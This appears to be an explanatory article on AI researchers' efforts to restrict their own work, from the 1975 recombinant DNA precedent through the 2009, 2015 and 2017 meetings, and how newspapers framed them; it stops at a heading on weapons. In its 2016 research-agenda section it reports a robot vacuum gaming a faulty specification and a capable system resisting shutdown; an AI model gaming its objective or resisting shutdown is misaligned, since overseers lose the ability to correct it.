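# Calls by AI researchers to restrict their own work, and how the press reports them

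## What does it mean for AI researchers to regulate themselves, and where did the idea come from?

Since 2009, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have repeatedly tried to limit their own field. They have met to discuss long-term dangers, signed letters and pledges against autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack), and held back some of their results. In 2023 and 2026, some of them called for the companies that build the most capable systems to pause or slow down. Much of this activity is called self-regulation, which means limits that people or organisations set on their own work without being legally required to.

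Self-regulation is only one of the ways a society steers its science, though perhaps a more important one than it seems. The chapter *Existential Risk and Science Governance* treats self-regulation as central to how technologies develop, and warns that a narrow view of governance misses many of the available tools.

Forms of self-regulation differ in what and whom they restrict. In a moratorium, or pause, a whole field stops a defined kind of research for a set time or until some condition is met, as molecular biologists did with certain gene-splicing experiments in 1974. A pledge commits only the people who make it. The geneticist Roy Curtiss made one in the summer of 1974, when he wrote to colleagues that he would stop one class of those experiments and not start another. Principles, such as the well-known 23 Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, are less binding still, because the people who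 adopt them agree on how work ought to be done and then decide for themselves what that requires of them. Restraint in publishing limits who gets the results, but not the research itself. OpenAI did this in February 2019, when it announced its language model GPT-2 but at first released only a smaller version.

Researchers can also ask governments to impose limits, as many did in 2015 when they called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. This is not self-regulation, even though researchers start it, because a ban would bind people who never signed anything and officials would enforce it. One document often mixes these forms, as the most famous example did.

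### The recombinant DNA precedent

The model of self-regulation that AI researchers keep citing comes from biology. It is named after Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast where molecular biologists met in 1975 and where a group of AI researchers, with that precedent in mind, met in 2009. In *The Asilomar Conference*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that works on risks from advanced AI, Grace (2015) examined what people worried about AI could learn from the 1975 meeting. She found the parallel imperfect because the biologists faced hazards from experiments they were about to do, while most AI safety work at the time concerned dangers fifteen or more years away.

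Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) gives the fullest account of the dispute over it. Fredrickson directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975 to 1981. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack phoned him to object. Berg asked other scientists, found that some shared the worry, and postponed that part of his work. Within two years, a newly isolated enzyme that cuts DNA so that the loose ends stick to other pieces had made splicing far easier. Scientists at a conference in June 1973 voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg for help.

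His committee published its answer in July 1974. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment voluntarily. Type 1 would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that such strains did not already have. Type 2 would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories made three further requests:

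- that colleagues weigh carefully any plan to put animal DNA into bacteria;
- that the director of the NIH consider setting up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines;
- that scientists from all over the world meet early the following year.

They conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that the halt would postpone or perhaps end some worthwhile research.

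Nobody had the power to enforce the moratorium. Many scientists protested, and the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson told *Nature* that he wished the Americans had written less pompously. Yet the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". It had some official backing in at least one country. Fredrickson records that the French state research agency imposed a similar halt that summer through its grant reviews.

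The promised meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg settled the invitation list himself, with about 90 Americans and another 60 people from twelve other countries. Nearly all were leading molecular biologists, and none attended on behalf of an organisation. A few lawyers came to speak. The organisers also invited sixteen journalists, from the *New York Times*, *Rolling Stone* and *Nature* among others, who had to agree to file nothing until the conference was over. Reporters could use tape recorders to prepare their stories but could not broadcast the tapes. Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, recalled in the DNA Learning Center's *The media at Asilomar, Sydney Brenner* that he alone voted to make them switch off their recorders when the official recording stopped. These terms gave reporters an unusually close view of the quarrels, but by the time they could publish, the scientists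 had reached an agreement, which they could report too.

The participants argued much more about the conditions for continuing the work than about whether to continue it. On the third evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, described what the courts might do to a scientist whose organism harmed someone, and by most accounts this frightened the audience into wanting a result. The organisers sat up that night drafting a statement. In the morning Brenner proposed a test of opinion: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Hands went up all over the room. Only four or five people opposed the full statement at the end, among them James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the halt.

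Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, based the agreement on the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They set out four levels of containment.

| Level | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazard accurately and expect very little | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
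| Low | The organism is new, but the evidence suggests it is not appreciably more harmful | No pipetting by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | The organism might well cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, negative air pressure, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | The organism could do severe harm | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria |

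A biologist who wanted to copy random fragments of mammalian DNA in bacteria, for example, needed a moderate-risk laboratory, because mammalian DNA was more likely to contain viruses that infect people. Copying fragments of frog DNA usually required only a low-risk laboratory. Three kinds of work stayed off limits: copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of a culture that might make something harmful. Berg and colleagues called the risk assignments interim and expected to raise or lower them as evidence came in.

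The day after the meeting closed, a new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories, and in June 1976 the NIH issued full guidelines. Researchers had to follow them to receive NIH money, which paid for most of the field. Companies were free to ignore the rules, but Grace found that they followed them anyway, because of social pressure and because they could afford to. It matters for any comparison with AI that the purely voluntary phase lasted about seven months. After that, a government agency backed the rules with its funding. A grant condition doesn't compel anyone as a law does, but it is much firmer than a promise among colleagues.

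### Who was not in the room

Asilomar drew criticism before it ended. On the third morning, participants received an open letter from the activist group Science for the People, signed by geneticists and molecular biologists. The signatories wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say, and doubted that the profession could regulate the technology wisely on its own. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Anderson objected instead that the experts had the wrong expertise, since hardly anyone present had handled dangerous germs.

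The organisers had also deliberately kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings off the agenda. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, objected that this limited the discussion to experiments the participants wanted to do and left out commercial use and misuse. The narrowing continued after the meeting. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, the American debate of 1975 to 1977 moved from the moral question of altering human nature to arguments about regulation and the accidental release of germs.

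Some of what the Asilomar meeting left out was already happening. Cobb (2025) notes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret bioweapons programme that involved members of its Asilomar delegation. A few weeks before the conference, Berg had learned to his horror that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had quietly moved to patent a key splicing technique. Cobb argues that if this had come out at the time, the whole exercise would have looked like a way of getting rich.

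Writing around the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar in 2025 examined the scientists' motives. Cobb writes that most participants accepted rules because they feared that federal regulation would be worse. The blog Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) describes the scientists as performing responsibility by publicly declaring their restraint before anyone could impose it. The harshest critic, Hurlbut (2025), argues in *Taking responsibility* that this style of self-regulation may win public acquiescence for a while but has in the long run bred "reactive distrust".

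Berg (2004) answered the older criticisms in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, an essay for the Nobel Prize website. He argued that the omitted subjects were still far off, while the laboratory hazards were immediate and the scientists themselves had raised them. His defence rested mainly on the scientists' role. He argued that people trusted the process because the warning came from those with every incentive to keep quiet, and because more than a tenth of those present were journalists free to criticise what they had seen. The scientists had a further excuse for omitting weapons, since states had already agreed on a treaty. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that the Biological Weapons Convention came into effect a month after Asilomar, and that governments had produced the treaty while individual scientists were behind the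 meeting.

The anniversary meeting gives Berg's defence some support. Its organisers brought some 300 people from six continents to Asilomar to discuss five broad themes. The guests included social scientists, activists, artists and (as Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* records) 60 younger "next-generation leaders". Even adopting a position document for each theme soon proved unfeasible, so the organisers published 27 "entreaties" instead, each of which needed the backing of only about 30 attendees. Cobb, who was there, does not count this as a failure, but it suggests that the 1975 meeting reached agreement partly because its organisers had kept the question narrow and invited similar people. The critics still seem to have the stronger case that a small group of experts should not have settled the matter. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist, has come to believe that researchers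 should not be the only ones with a say, as he explained in a report carried by Michigan Public (2025).

### What made the halt workable

Several features of the 1974 halt are useful for comparison with later cases. The field was tiny, which in Imperiale's view made it possible to keep things more or less under control. The people who called for the halt were among the field's leaders and were giving up experiments of their own. They named only two types of experiment, and Grace reports that they kept the list short partly so that others would accept it. The halt was also meant to be temporary, since the letter called for a meeting within months. Few companies had money at stake yet, and those that did were not publicizing it. The scientists were also motivated by fear that Congress or the courts would step in if they did nothing.

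The NIH's control over funding helps to explain why laboratories obeyed the guidelines after 1975, but they had observed the moratorium before funding depended on compliance. In those months they were following something closer to a norm, a shared sense of what colleagues would tolerate.

We can draw only limited conclusions from this single case, partly because much of the evidence about why it worked comes from people who took part. The danger also turned out to be slight. Berg counts hundreds of millions of experiments since then without a documented hazard to public health. The biologists managed to stop together for seven months, but nobody knows whether they could have stopped for ten years if the experiments had looked dangerous and the rewards had been large. Berg himself doubted that the model would work for later disputes, in which economic interests and irreconcilable values were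 already entrenched.

### A computer scientist proposes giving things up

In April 2000, a quarter of a century after Asilomar, Bill Joy made a far larger demand in a *Wired* essay titled "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a major computer company. He was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things at the scale of molecules) and robotics. He argued that all three could produce things that copy themselves, so the harm from one mistake or malicious act might multiply. Unlike nuclear weapons, which had required rare materials and huge installations, these technologies might require little more than knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. He expected computers to be powerful enough by about 2030 to make intelligent robots possible, and feared that such robots might eventually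 displace people.

He proposed what he called relinquishment, which meant giving up the development of technologies that are too dangerous and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He wanted international verification, like that used in arms control, and a code of conduct for scientists and engineers similar to the Hippocratic oath. His proposal included self-regulation but went much further.

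Joy's essay caused a stir well outside computing, partly because he was not opposed to technology, but it did not bring about a halt. John Seely Brown, then chief scientist at the technology company Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid replied that Joy had overlooked the institutions, markets and habits that shape how people use machines. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, accepted that the dangers were real but rejected relinquishment on such a scale. He argued that it would deprive people of enormous benefits and drive the work underground. He preferred to give up narrower things, such as machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment. Joy's plan was fairly clearly weaker than the 1974 letter. It covered whole fields rather than the two types of experiment named by Berg's committee, it offered no date or test for resuming, and many of the people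 he wanted to stop worked for companies.

Most people learned of Joy's argument, like the biologists' agreement, through the press, and journalists have to choose how to tell such a story. Communication researchers call the angle they choose a frame. It includes what the problem is, who caused it, how to judge it and what should be done. The 1975 vote that ended the moratorium, for example, could be framed in at least two ways. One reporter might write that scientists had discovered a possible danger in their own work, made a real sacrifice by stopping, and now agreed on careful rules. In that story the problem is an uncertain hazard, the scientists come out well, and the sensible course is to let them continue. Another might write that 150 specialists, meeting by invitation, had voted to resume research that could endanger people who had no say. Here the problem is who decides, the scientists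 look like interested parties, and the remedy is a public hearing. Both reports could be factually accurate. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, took something like the second view in 1976. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground*, its deliberations recast the hazards of recombinant DNA as an issue of urban public health, and so a matter for the people who lived next to the laboratories.

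## What did the first AI meetings decide, and what did newspapers say they had decided?

AI researchers first held a meeting modeled on Asilomar in 2009, and they met again in 2015 and 2017 to discuss where their field was heading. None of these meetings halted research or called for a halt. But someone who read only the newspaper headlines about the 2009 and 2015 meetings could easily have concluded that scientists were planning to restrict AI research.

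### The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, convened the 2009 meeting as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In 2008 he had commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he chaired with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. Most of its 25 members were established AI researchers, including Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz and Sebastian Thrun. They talked by phone and email for several months, and most of them met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February.

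AAAI asked the panel to consider whether people might lose control of intelligent machines, how such machines would affect the economy and the law, and what anyone could usefully do beforehand. It also asked whether research guidelines would be worth having, and one of the panel's three focus groups had "Guidelines" in its title. Limits on research were therefore within the panel's remit, so reporters had a basis for mentioning them.

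The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), issued an interim report in August 2009, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, on the work of three subgroups. One had looked at fears familiar from science fiction, above all the "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, which then do the same. The panelists reviewed earlier writing on the idea and were sceptical overall about both the explosion and any large-scale loss of control. But they wanted more research on how to understand and check the behaviour of complex systems. Some also wanted a sharper definition of an intelligence explosion, so that researchers could work out how likely its different versions were. The subgroup suggested telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to problems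 closer at hand.

A second subgroup dealt with those closer problems. Its members wanted better ways to protect privacy, and systems that could explain their reasoning and hand control back to a person smoothly. They also worried that criminals might use future malware to study someone for a long time and then do something costly in secret. The chairs knew of no such attack, but thought it wise to work on defences before criminals tried one.

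The remaining subgroup took up law and ethics. It discussed who should pay when an autonomous system causes harm nobody foresaw, and what might happen when machines advise on medical treatment or weapons targeting. It also asked what it would mean for people to live with machines that appear to care about them but don't.

Nearly all of the panel's recommendations called for additional efforts, such as more research, vigilance or conversation with ethicists and lawyers, and nothing in the report would have stopped or slowed any experiment.

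Horvitz and Selman also qualified the comparison with biology. They wrote that they had picked Asilomar mainly because it was a fabulous place for a reflective meeting, and partly for its symbolism. They shared the biologists' sense of social responsibility and hoped to write something just as crisp. But the biologists had met during a moratorium to settle an urgent problem, while AI had advanced gradually, at a pace AI scientists openly called somewhat disappointing. Some panelists thought the sense of urgency came from non-experts, when a book and a forthcoming film were promoting the "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence would transform everything.

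Not every panelist shared the "overall" scepticism in the chairs' summary. According to Computational Complexity's *The Singularity* (2009), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, the panelist David McAllester thought the singularity would definitely happen eventually and could come within a couple of decades. He expected computers that people can easily converse with to come first, followed by a computer that repeatedly improves itself. McAllester chaired the focus group on pace, concerns and control, the subjects on which the chairs reported scepticism.

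Hibbard (2010), writing from within the field, soon objected to the reassuring tone. In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, he grouped the panel's advice about outreach with soothing statements by Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, and argued that the threat was real. People would make nearly the opposite complaint about the newspapers.

### Markoff's front-page story

John Markoff's *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) appeared on The New York Times' website on 25 July and on the paper's front page that Sunday. The panel it described had met in private, and the chairs had not yet published a report or anything else. Some participants were just beginning to talk about the meeting with colleagues and in interviews.

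The headline led with the scientists' worry and presented it as a worry about being outsmarted. The caption under a photograph of a robot plugging itself into a wall socket read "Servant now, master later?" Markoff opened with the same robot, computer viruses that nobody could stop, and Predator drones, which he described as close to machines that can kill on their own. He then framed the story around a group of computer scientists who were "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI and were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control.

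The part about limits is defensible, given what AAAI had asked the panel to consider. The part about alarm is much harder to reconcile with the August report. In it, the chairs described deep enthusiasm and optimism among the panelists, and said that people in the field found its progress a little slow.

Markoff's examples did not fit the headline, because none of the machines he described needed to be cleverer than a person to cause trouble. Besides the robot, the viruses and the drones, he mentioned experimental medical systems that simulate empathy, speech software that a criminal could use to impersonate someone, programs that mine personal information from phones, and self-driving cars that might take people's jobs. Researchers had raised such concerns, and several appear in the report. But the headline made each example look like a step towards machines taking over.

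Markoff did report the scepticism. In his fifth paragraph, he wrote that the scientists agreed they were a long way from HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In the sixth, he wrote that they "generally discounted" the possibility of highly centralised superintelligences and the idea that intelligence might arise spontaneously on the internet. Further down, Horvitz compared the hopes of some technologists to the Rapture, the Christian belief that the faithful will be taken up to heaven. He said the association had felt obliged to make some sort of statement because other people were so concerned about intelligent machines. A reader who got that far could have inferred that the panel was partly a response to alarm among outsiders. The headline presented the machines as the problem, but many of the panelists thought the public's beliefs about machines were part of the problem.

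Markoff also wrote that the panel was looking for ways to steer research towards improving society and away from catastrophe, and that some research might, for instance, take place in a high-security laboratory. The laboratory idea was the most concrete restriction anyone mentioned in 2009, and it resembles the biologists' containment rules of 1975, but it is missing from the August report. Perhaps the panel dropped it, or perhaps Horvitz had only been thinking aloud.

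The story also included Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University. Berg advised scientists to engage the public before the two sides became entrenched, as they had over genetically modified food. Mitchell recalled arriving at Asilomar as an optimist who thought Bill Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions. He said he left wanting to speak out more. The subject he named was the vast amount of data that companies and others collect about people's lives, though his remark can at first read like a conversion to Joy's fears.

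Markoff got the date of the meeting slightly wrong, but his article otherwise contained few clear errors. It would be unfair to blame him for departing from a report that did not exist yet. The article's order and emphasis were misleading, however. Fortnow, who knew several of the panelists, thought it read a bit like bad science fiction.

Other outlets then repeated the story without its qualifications. The Week's *When robots outsmart us*, a round-up of reactions, reported that AAAI was "considering self-imposed limits" on technology that could run amok, such as autonomous killing drones. In August, Arlidge (2009) wrote in *Scientists Fear a Revolt by Killer Robots*, on the London paper's website Times Online, that scientists were so worried that they had held "a secret meeting to discuss limiting their research". The meeting had been private, but before the article appeared the panel had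 presented its findings at a scientific conference and the AAAI president had talked about the meeting to the *New York Times*.

Campbell (2009) based a quite different article, *Smart machines*, on that conference presentation. It appeared in *New Scientist* two days after Markoff's story. Campbell also began with an invasion by intelligent machines, but allowed that readers might find the scenario laughable. He then described what panelists had told colleagues at the conference, held in Pasadena on 15 July. They all agreed that human-level AI was possible in principle, but their estimates of when it might arrive ranged from 20 to 1,000 years. Most doubted that machines would set off a runaway chain reaction of self-improvement in the foreseeable future, since no existing project seemed likely to lead to a system that could improve itself. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University suggested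 that the singularity was perhaps not the biggest worry.

The panelists were more anxious about malware that could imitate a person. A thief might plant a virus on someone's phone that would silently monitor their messages, calls, diary and bank details, then impersonate the owner with little further guidance. Most researchers thought they could write such a virus themselves, and Mitchell concluded that organised criminals could too. Campbell did not mention limits on research, though he asked what precautions scientists should take. When the question of an AI researcher's responsibility came up, Selman answered, "We're starting to think about it."

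Campbell's account also shows that the panelists were already expressing their scepticism in public ten days before the *Times* published, so the August report was not simply a retreat after embarrassing headlines.

The 2008–2009 panel had a more lasting influence as a model for studying AI than for restraining it. In Microsoft's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz traces the project of that name, a century-long programme of periodic AI reviews based at Stanford, back to the panel.

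### Puerto Rico and the letter on research priorities

In January 2015, at a meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, Selman said he thought a good fraction of his colleagues had changed their minds. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had organised the meeting. In his slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the 2009 panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency. The panelists had found warnings from outside the field too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Now, Selman wrote, progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

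The main reason he gave was that machine perception had begun to work. For fifty years, researchers had written programs for reasoning and planning on the assumption that something else would handle sight and hearing. In his view, even Stanley, the self-driving car of 2005, had driven blind. Now that systems were beginning to see and hear, researchers could use all those older techniques. He also pointed to deep learning, which few had expected to succeed and which had needed far more computing power and data than anyone had in the 1980s. Companies, he added, were spending at a scale new to the field. Many problems remained unsolved. He doubted, for example, that a machine reading that a large ball crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam" would have the common sense to know that "it" meant the table.

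Selman found no agreement on what to do about any of this, and he explained why the 1975 solution would not transfer easily. The biologists' experiments had posed immediate risks, and physical containment had done much to reduce them. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but they would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, since face recognition already existed and self-driving cars need much the same autonomy as drones. He preferred to build safeguards into the systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or a separate program to monitor them.

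According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the meeting ran from 2 to 5 January, with Horvitz, Selman and the founders of the AI company DeepMind on its organising committee. The programme covered jobs, law and the route to human-level AI, and included a full session on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction. The entrepreneur Elon Musk spoke in that session. The organisers admitted no journalists and forbade participants to share anyone's remarks without permission, so that people would talk freely. Reporters had watched the scientists argue in 1975, but in 2015 they received a letter instead.

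That letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), came out on Sunday 11 January. It is four paragraphs long and mostly optimistic. The signatories wrote that AI was progressing steadily, its benefits could be huge, and ending disease and poverty was not unthinkable. They named the 2008–2009 panel as one of the efforts that had prompted them. They recommended only more research on making increasingly capable systems robust and beneficial, explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do," and did not ask anyone to stop, slow down or publish less.

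Over 8,000 people eventually signed the letter, including the heads of AI research at large companies and many of the field's leading academics. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and all three founders of DeepMind were among them. The letter was easy to sign because the signatories gave up nothing, unlike Berg and his colleagues, who had given up experiments of their own in 1974. Some signatories also stood to gain if funders took their advice.

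A longer companion document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), set out what the research might be. For the near term it covered effects on employment, liability for self-driving cars, privacy, and whether anyone could define and enforce a ban on autonomous weapons. It also divided the problem of making a system safe into four parts:

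- verification, or proving that the system meets its formal specification;
- validity, or making sure that a system which meets its specification does not behave badly anyway;
- security against people who try to manipulate it;
- control, or the ability of people to correct it once it is running.

To illustrate validity, they described a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its own container, it may meet this faulty specification perfectly by endlessly dumping the same dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again.

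In their section on the long term, Russell and colleagues discussed superintelligence. They compared research on it to home insurance, which makes sense even though a fire is unlikely. They warned that a very capable system might resist being switched off, because it could not then finish its task. But on the intelligence explosion, they quoted both the 2009 panel's scepticism and its wish for more research. They also vigorously rejected the label "anti-AI", which people had applied to their agenda.

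### The headlines of January 2015

The BBC's headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, was close to the opposite of the truth, since the experts had recommended expanding research. The story itself was better. It opened with a pledge to ensure that AI research benefits mankind, mentioned disease and poverty, and described work on unemployment and on limiting the damage if a system in charge of infrastructure broke down. But it also had a subheading about "rampant AI", and its most frightening lines came from the BBC's December interview with the physicist Stephen Hawking, not from the letter, which he had signed.

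Statt's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (2015), on the technology site CNET, began by conceding that a sociopathic supercomputer able to enslave mankind was decades away. It then said that experts were already working to stave off the worst "when -- not if" machines became smarter than people, and described the letter as a pledge to coordinate progress so that AI would not grow beyond human control. It quoted the letter's actual recommendation only after that. Silicon Republic's *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal to keep AI from ending humanity* (2015) went further. Its headline reported a deal that nobody had made, and the article included a picture of the Terminator.

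Other journalists reported the same letter accurately. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research to avoid dangers of artificial intelligence* named the request in the headline, though it put the two celebrities first. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* said that the signatories were not calling for a ban on research or development, but its writer had the advantage of having signed the letter himself. The Register (2015) noted that the letter was considerably more upbeat than anything Musk or Hawking had been saying on their own. The closed meeting and short text therefore did not make the bad headlines inevitable.

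Erik Sofge thought they were inexcusable. In Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), published the same week, he called the BBC headline a falsehood and accused journalists of lying to their readers. He complained that neither the BBC nor CNET had quoted anyone who helped write the letter or its companion document. Instead, they had used old remarks by Musk and Hawking, who were not AI researchers. Sofge suspected that this was partly deliberate, because experts would usually tell reporters who phoned them that there was no emergency.

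He had made the calls himself. Selman told him that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria in the press and draw attention to more immediate problems, such as a mortgage company's software digging too far into an applicant's data. People could worry about superintelligence too, Selman said, but "it's not that big of a worry for us." Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, was alarmed that reporters had focused almost entirely on superintelligence. She had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people trying to build beneficial machines.

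Sofge then had to add an update, because Musk had announced that he was giving FLI $10 million to distribute as grants for research to keep AI beneficial. Musk had also talked in a video about outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. Sofge admitted that he had underplayed the institute's interest in immediate action on superintelligence, or perhaps underestimated how panicked Musk was.

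The correction was honest, but it affects only part of Sofge's case. He was still right about what the signatories had asked for. Musk's money paid for research, as they had recommended, so the meeting led to more AI research rather than restricting it. In its review of the year, the Future of Life Institute reported nearly 300 applications for funding. In the first round, 37 teams shared $7 million from Musk and a philanthropic foundation.

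Sofge was less convincing about motives. He had described the researchers who were extremely concerned about superintelligence as an extreme minority, and treated the subject as something journalists had dragged in. Yet the organisers had given it a quarter of the programme's main sessions after the opening overview, and the companion document ended with it. Selman, his best source, had also given a more complicated account a week or so earlier. In his slides, Selman described more researchers coming to see human-level AI "and beyond" as approaching, with no consensus on how to respond. Researchers could hold that view without being very worried, but it does not suggest that the field had settled the question or that only journalists were raising it. CNET's frightening opening summarised the letter poorly, though it reflected somewhat better what had brought some of the participants to Puerto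 Rico.

The organisers were partly responsible for the confusion. They wanted both a reassuringly moderate text and the attention that famous signatories bring, and reporters naturally asked what those signatories were afraid of. FLI did not seem to mind the result much. Its review of 2015 listed the BBC, CNET and *Popular Science* among the outlets that had featured the letter, without mentioning that one of them had accused the other two of misleading the public.

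Markoff, meanwhile, had changed his approach. In 2009 he had led with worried scientists, although most of them were sceptical. By May 2015 more of them had begun to take the long-term question seriously, but his story about a robotics competition, *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away* (Markoff, 2015), contrasted the fears of Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates with the clumsiness of real robots.

### The 2017 principles

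The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held another conference in January 2017, at Asilomar itself, and this time it wanted a statement about how people should develop AI. Its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the drafting. The organisers collected opinions from existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, and looked for overlaps that they could turn into a list of principles. They surveyed the participants before the meeting and revised the list heavily in response. At Asilomar, small groups discussed each principle, wrote some new ones, and in several cases produced competing versions of the same one. The organisers then polled the participants on every version and kept only principles that at least 90% of them supported.

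Twenty-three proposals reached the 90% threshold. The procedure was more systematic than the show of hands that ended the 1975 meeting, but it let about a tenth of the participants block any proposal. A proposal that would have forced some participants to give up their current projects therefore had little chance. The drafters could reach 90% most easily by choosing words that people with different opinions could all accept.

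Most of the principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) concern matters such as privacy, transparency and sharing benefits, but six have some bearing on restraint.

| Principle | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 5, Race Avoidance | Teams should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety standards | Which standards, and what a team should do if a rival won't cooperate |
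| 18, AI Arms Race | Avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons | Whether anyone may build such weapons at all |
| 19, Capability Caution | No strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI | What this means for work today |
| 21, Risks | Planning and precautions in proportion to the expected impact of a risk | Who estimates the impact |
| 22, Recursive Self-Improvement | Strict safety and control measures for systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves | Which measures, and who checks them |
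| 23, Common Good | Developing superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in line with widely shared ethical ideals | Who decides whether a project qualifies |

Principle 22 comes closest to the biologists' agreement, because it identifies a dangerous kind of work and requires special precautions. But the biologists had specified which precautions went with which experiments, and had temporarily ruled some experiments out. A laboratory director who wanted to follow Principle 22 would have had to invent the rules, and could have called almost any rules strict. The principle also shows that opinion had changed since 2009, when most panelists doubted that self-improving systems would appear in the foreseeable future. Principle 23 sets a condition on building superintelligence, which presupposes that someone may build it.

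The signatories' comments, which FLI published with the principles, show that people could accept the same wording while disagreeing about which risks to focus on. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with Principle 19 because scientists should not make unjustified assumptions, but it bothered him that the principle seemed to hint that superhuman AI might be just around the corner. He thought this was a distraction from job losses and from terrorists using AI to kill people. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville endorsed the principle because he thought people working on AI safety should assume that AI will become as capable as it possibly can, just as computer scientists in fields such as cryptography prepare for the worst case.

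The principle on weapons had more conviction behind it. Toby Walsh, who had helped launch an open letter against autonomous weapons in 2015, said that militaries were already in an arms race, with AI too stupid to tell soldiers from civilians. Stefano Ermon of Stanford did not want his own contributions to the field to harm anyone, a firmer personal commitment than the principle required.

Participants also supplied some of the earliest accounts of the conference. CSER (2017), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, whose three co-founders all took part in the programme, told its readers that AI leaders had met to discuss how to make the technology beneficial. FLI ran interviews with people who had signed the principles. Both accounts were accurate and left out the killer robots that had featured in coverage in 2009 and 2015. But they also framed the event favourably, as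 a responsible profession foreseeing a challenge and agreeing on shared values. The 23 principles don't specify what any signatory would do differently, which a sceptical reporter might have asked about.

The principles eventually received 5,720 signatures, and FLI counts them among the most influential ever written on governing AI. They required no particular action, so a signatory could go on to build more capable systems, or campaign for a halt, without clearly breaking any of them. Some signatories, including Bengio, chose to campaign, and signed a letter FLI published in March 2023 calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. The letter quoted Principle 20, which says that people should plan for and manage advanced AI with care and resources to match its importance, and said that nobody was doing so.

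## Have researchers kept AI and robots out of weapons?

Researchers have not kept AI and robots out of weapons. They persuaded one university to rule out some military work and one very large company to do the same for almost seven years, and some researchers have personally refused such work. AI researchers have campaigned longer against autonomous weapons than against anything else in their field, but in most of what they have signed since 2009, they asked governments to act and made no commitments themselves.

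Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that an autonomous weapon picks its own targets, so the person who switches it on may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. A drone flown by remote control is not autonomous if a person picks each target, and some autonomous weapons use no AI. So a researcher can help an army in many ways without working on an autonomous weapon, for example by writing software that ranks targets for an officer to approve.

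### Letters, a pledge and a promise

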